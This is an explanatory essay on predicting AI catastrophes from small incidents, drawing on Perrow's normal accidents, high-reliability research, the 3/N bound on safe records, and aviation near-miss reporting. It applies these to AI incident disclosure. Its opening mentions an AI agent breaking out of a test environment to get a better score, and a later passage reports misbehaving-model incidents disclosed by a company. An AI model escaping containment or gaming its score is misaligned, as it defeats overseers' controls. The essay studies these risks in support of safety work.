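Small accidents can therefore help predict large ones when the two share causes. Most AI incidents don't share causes with a catastrophe in which people lose control of a general AI. Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database up to September 2025, about a quarter of all the incidents in it. Deepfakes are mostly deliberate misuse, so a surge in them raises the total without making a loss of control more likely. An agent that breaks out of a test environment to get a better score is much more like the releases at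 Texas City, because the same incentive and the same weak barriers could lead to a larger escape.

### Accidents that no single part explains

Shared causes can be hard to find if a large accident comes from interactions between parts of a system. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel made it appear closed. Other valves, which were closed, blocked the backup water supply. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. Each problem was fairly ordinary, but together they destroyed the reactor.

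Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to correct a mistake in one department. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, as did the stock market during the Flash Crash. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the system's structure produces them, not because they happen often.

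Matthijs Maas applied normal accident theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even narrow AI often runs under competitive pressure and in networks of opaque, tightly coupled systems, so an error can spread before anyone notices it. For example, an AI that sends payments itself is more tightly coupled to the bank account than one that drafts them for a clerk to approve. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy used the theory to direct attention to the system around an AI instead of the root cause of each accident.

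Coupling has probably increased since then. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of organisations on the same day. A record of failures at individual companies would give little warning of such an event.

The rival view comes from research on high-reliability organisations. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began this work at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1980s, studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. They found that these complex, tightly coupled operations had remarkably few serious accidents. They credited constant training, spare capacity, and the habits of treating small errors as warnings and letting the person who knows most take charge in an emergency.

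Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow. In one of his cases, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he mistook for a saboteur, and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

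Neither view is easy to refute. A believer in Perrow can say that an organisation without accidents has been lucky so far, and a believer in high reliability can say that any organisation with an accident wasn't reliable enough. The optimistic view is weaker when applied to AI, because AI companies replace their models every few months, while an aircraft carrier's crew can practise with much the same equipment for years.

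### How much a clean record proves

No AI accident has yet caused a catastrophe. Statisticians can calculate how much reassurance such a record gives. Suppose that each of N independent trials has the same chance p of disaster. The chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest p that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 safe trials, the 95% upper bound on the risk per trial is therefore about 3%. If the risk were that high, the next 100 trials would have a 95% chance of including a disaster. It takes about three million safe trials to bring the bound down to one in a million.

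The space shuttle, for example, flew 24 missions without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. Those flights could show only that the risk was probably below about 12% per flight. Yet NASA's managers had put it at around 1 in 100,000, according to the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident. The failure of a rubber seal destroyed *Challenger*. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, but managers had taken the safe landings as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

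The 3/N formula assumes independent trials. Conversations with the same chatbot model share its flaws, so counting the billions that people have as N would make the bound misleadingly small. The formula also applies only to systems like those already tried. Experiments by Pan and colleagues showed that an agent's behaviour can change abruptly when its network passes a certain size, so a long safe record with smaller models may not carry over to a larger one. No superintelligence has been tried, so N is zero and the formula gives no bound.

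### How aviation learned from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's.

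In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system to which any pilot or controller could describe a near miss, with some protection from punishment. In aviation, as McGregor explains, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", and one that burns somebody is an "accident". The two may differ only in luck, so investigating the first can help to prevent the second. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and gives shared accident and incident records part of the credit. (The figure comes from a blog, and better engines, instruments and training must also have helped.)

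Aviation became safer by using incident reports to find and fix faults, not by making incident totals small. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) found that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents did not have higher passenger death rates, and if anything had lower ones. Once investigators found a cause, regulators and manufacturers could fix the same fault in every aircraft of a type. Airlines also know how many flights they make, so they can tell whether a fix has worked.

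AI companies have only begun to collect and publish reports of incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that any employee could flag a suspected case of a model misbehaving. It said it would publish the simplest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later the company disclosed four more incidents, including two "critical" ones that it had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Better detection and more openness will raise the totals, which may be good news.

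The procedure is voluntary and covers one company. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Axios that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. A competitor that finds the same flaw in its own agents could still warn only its own staff, as United did in 1974.
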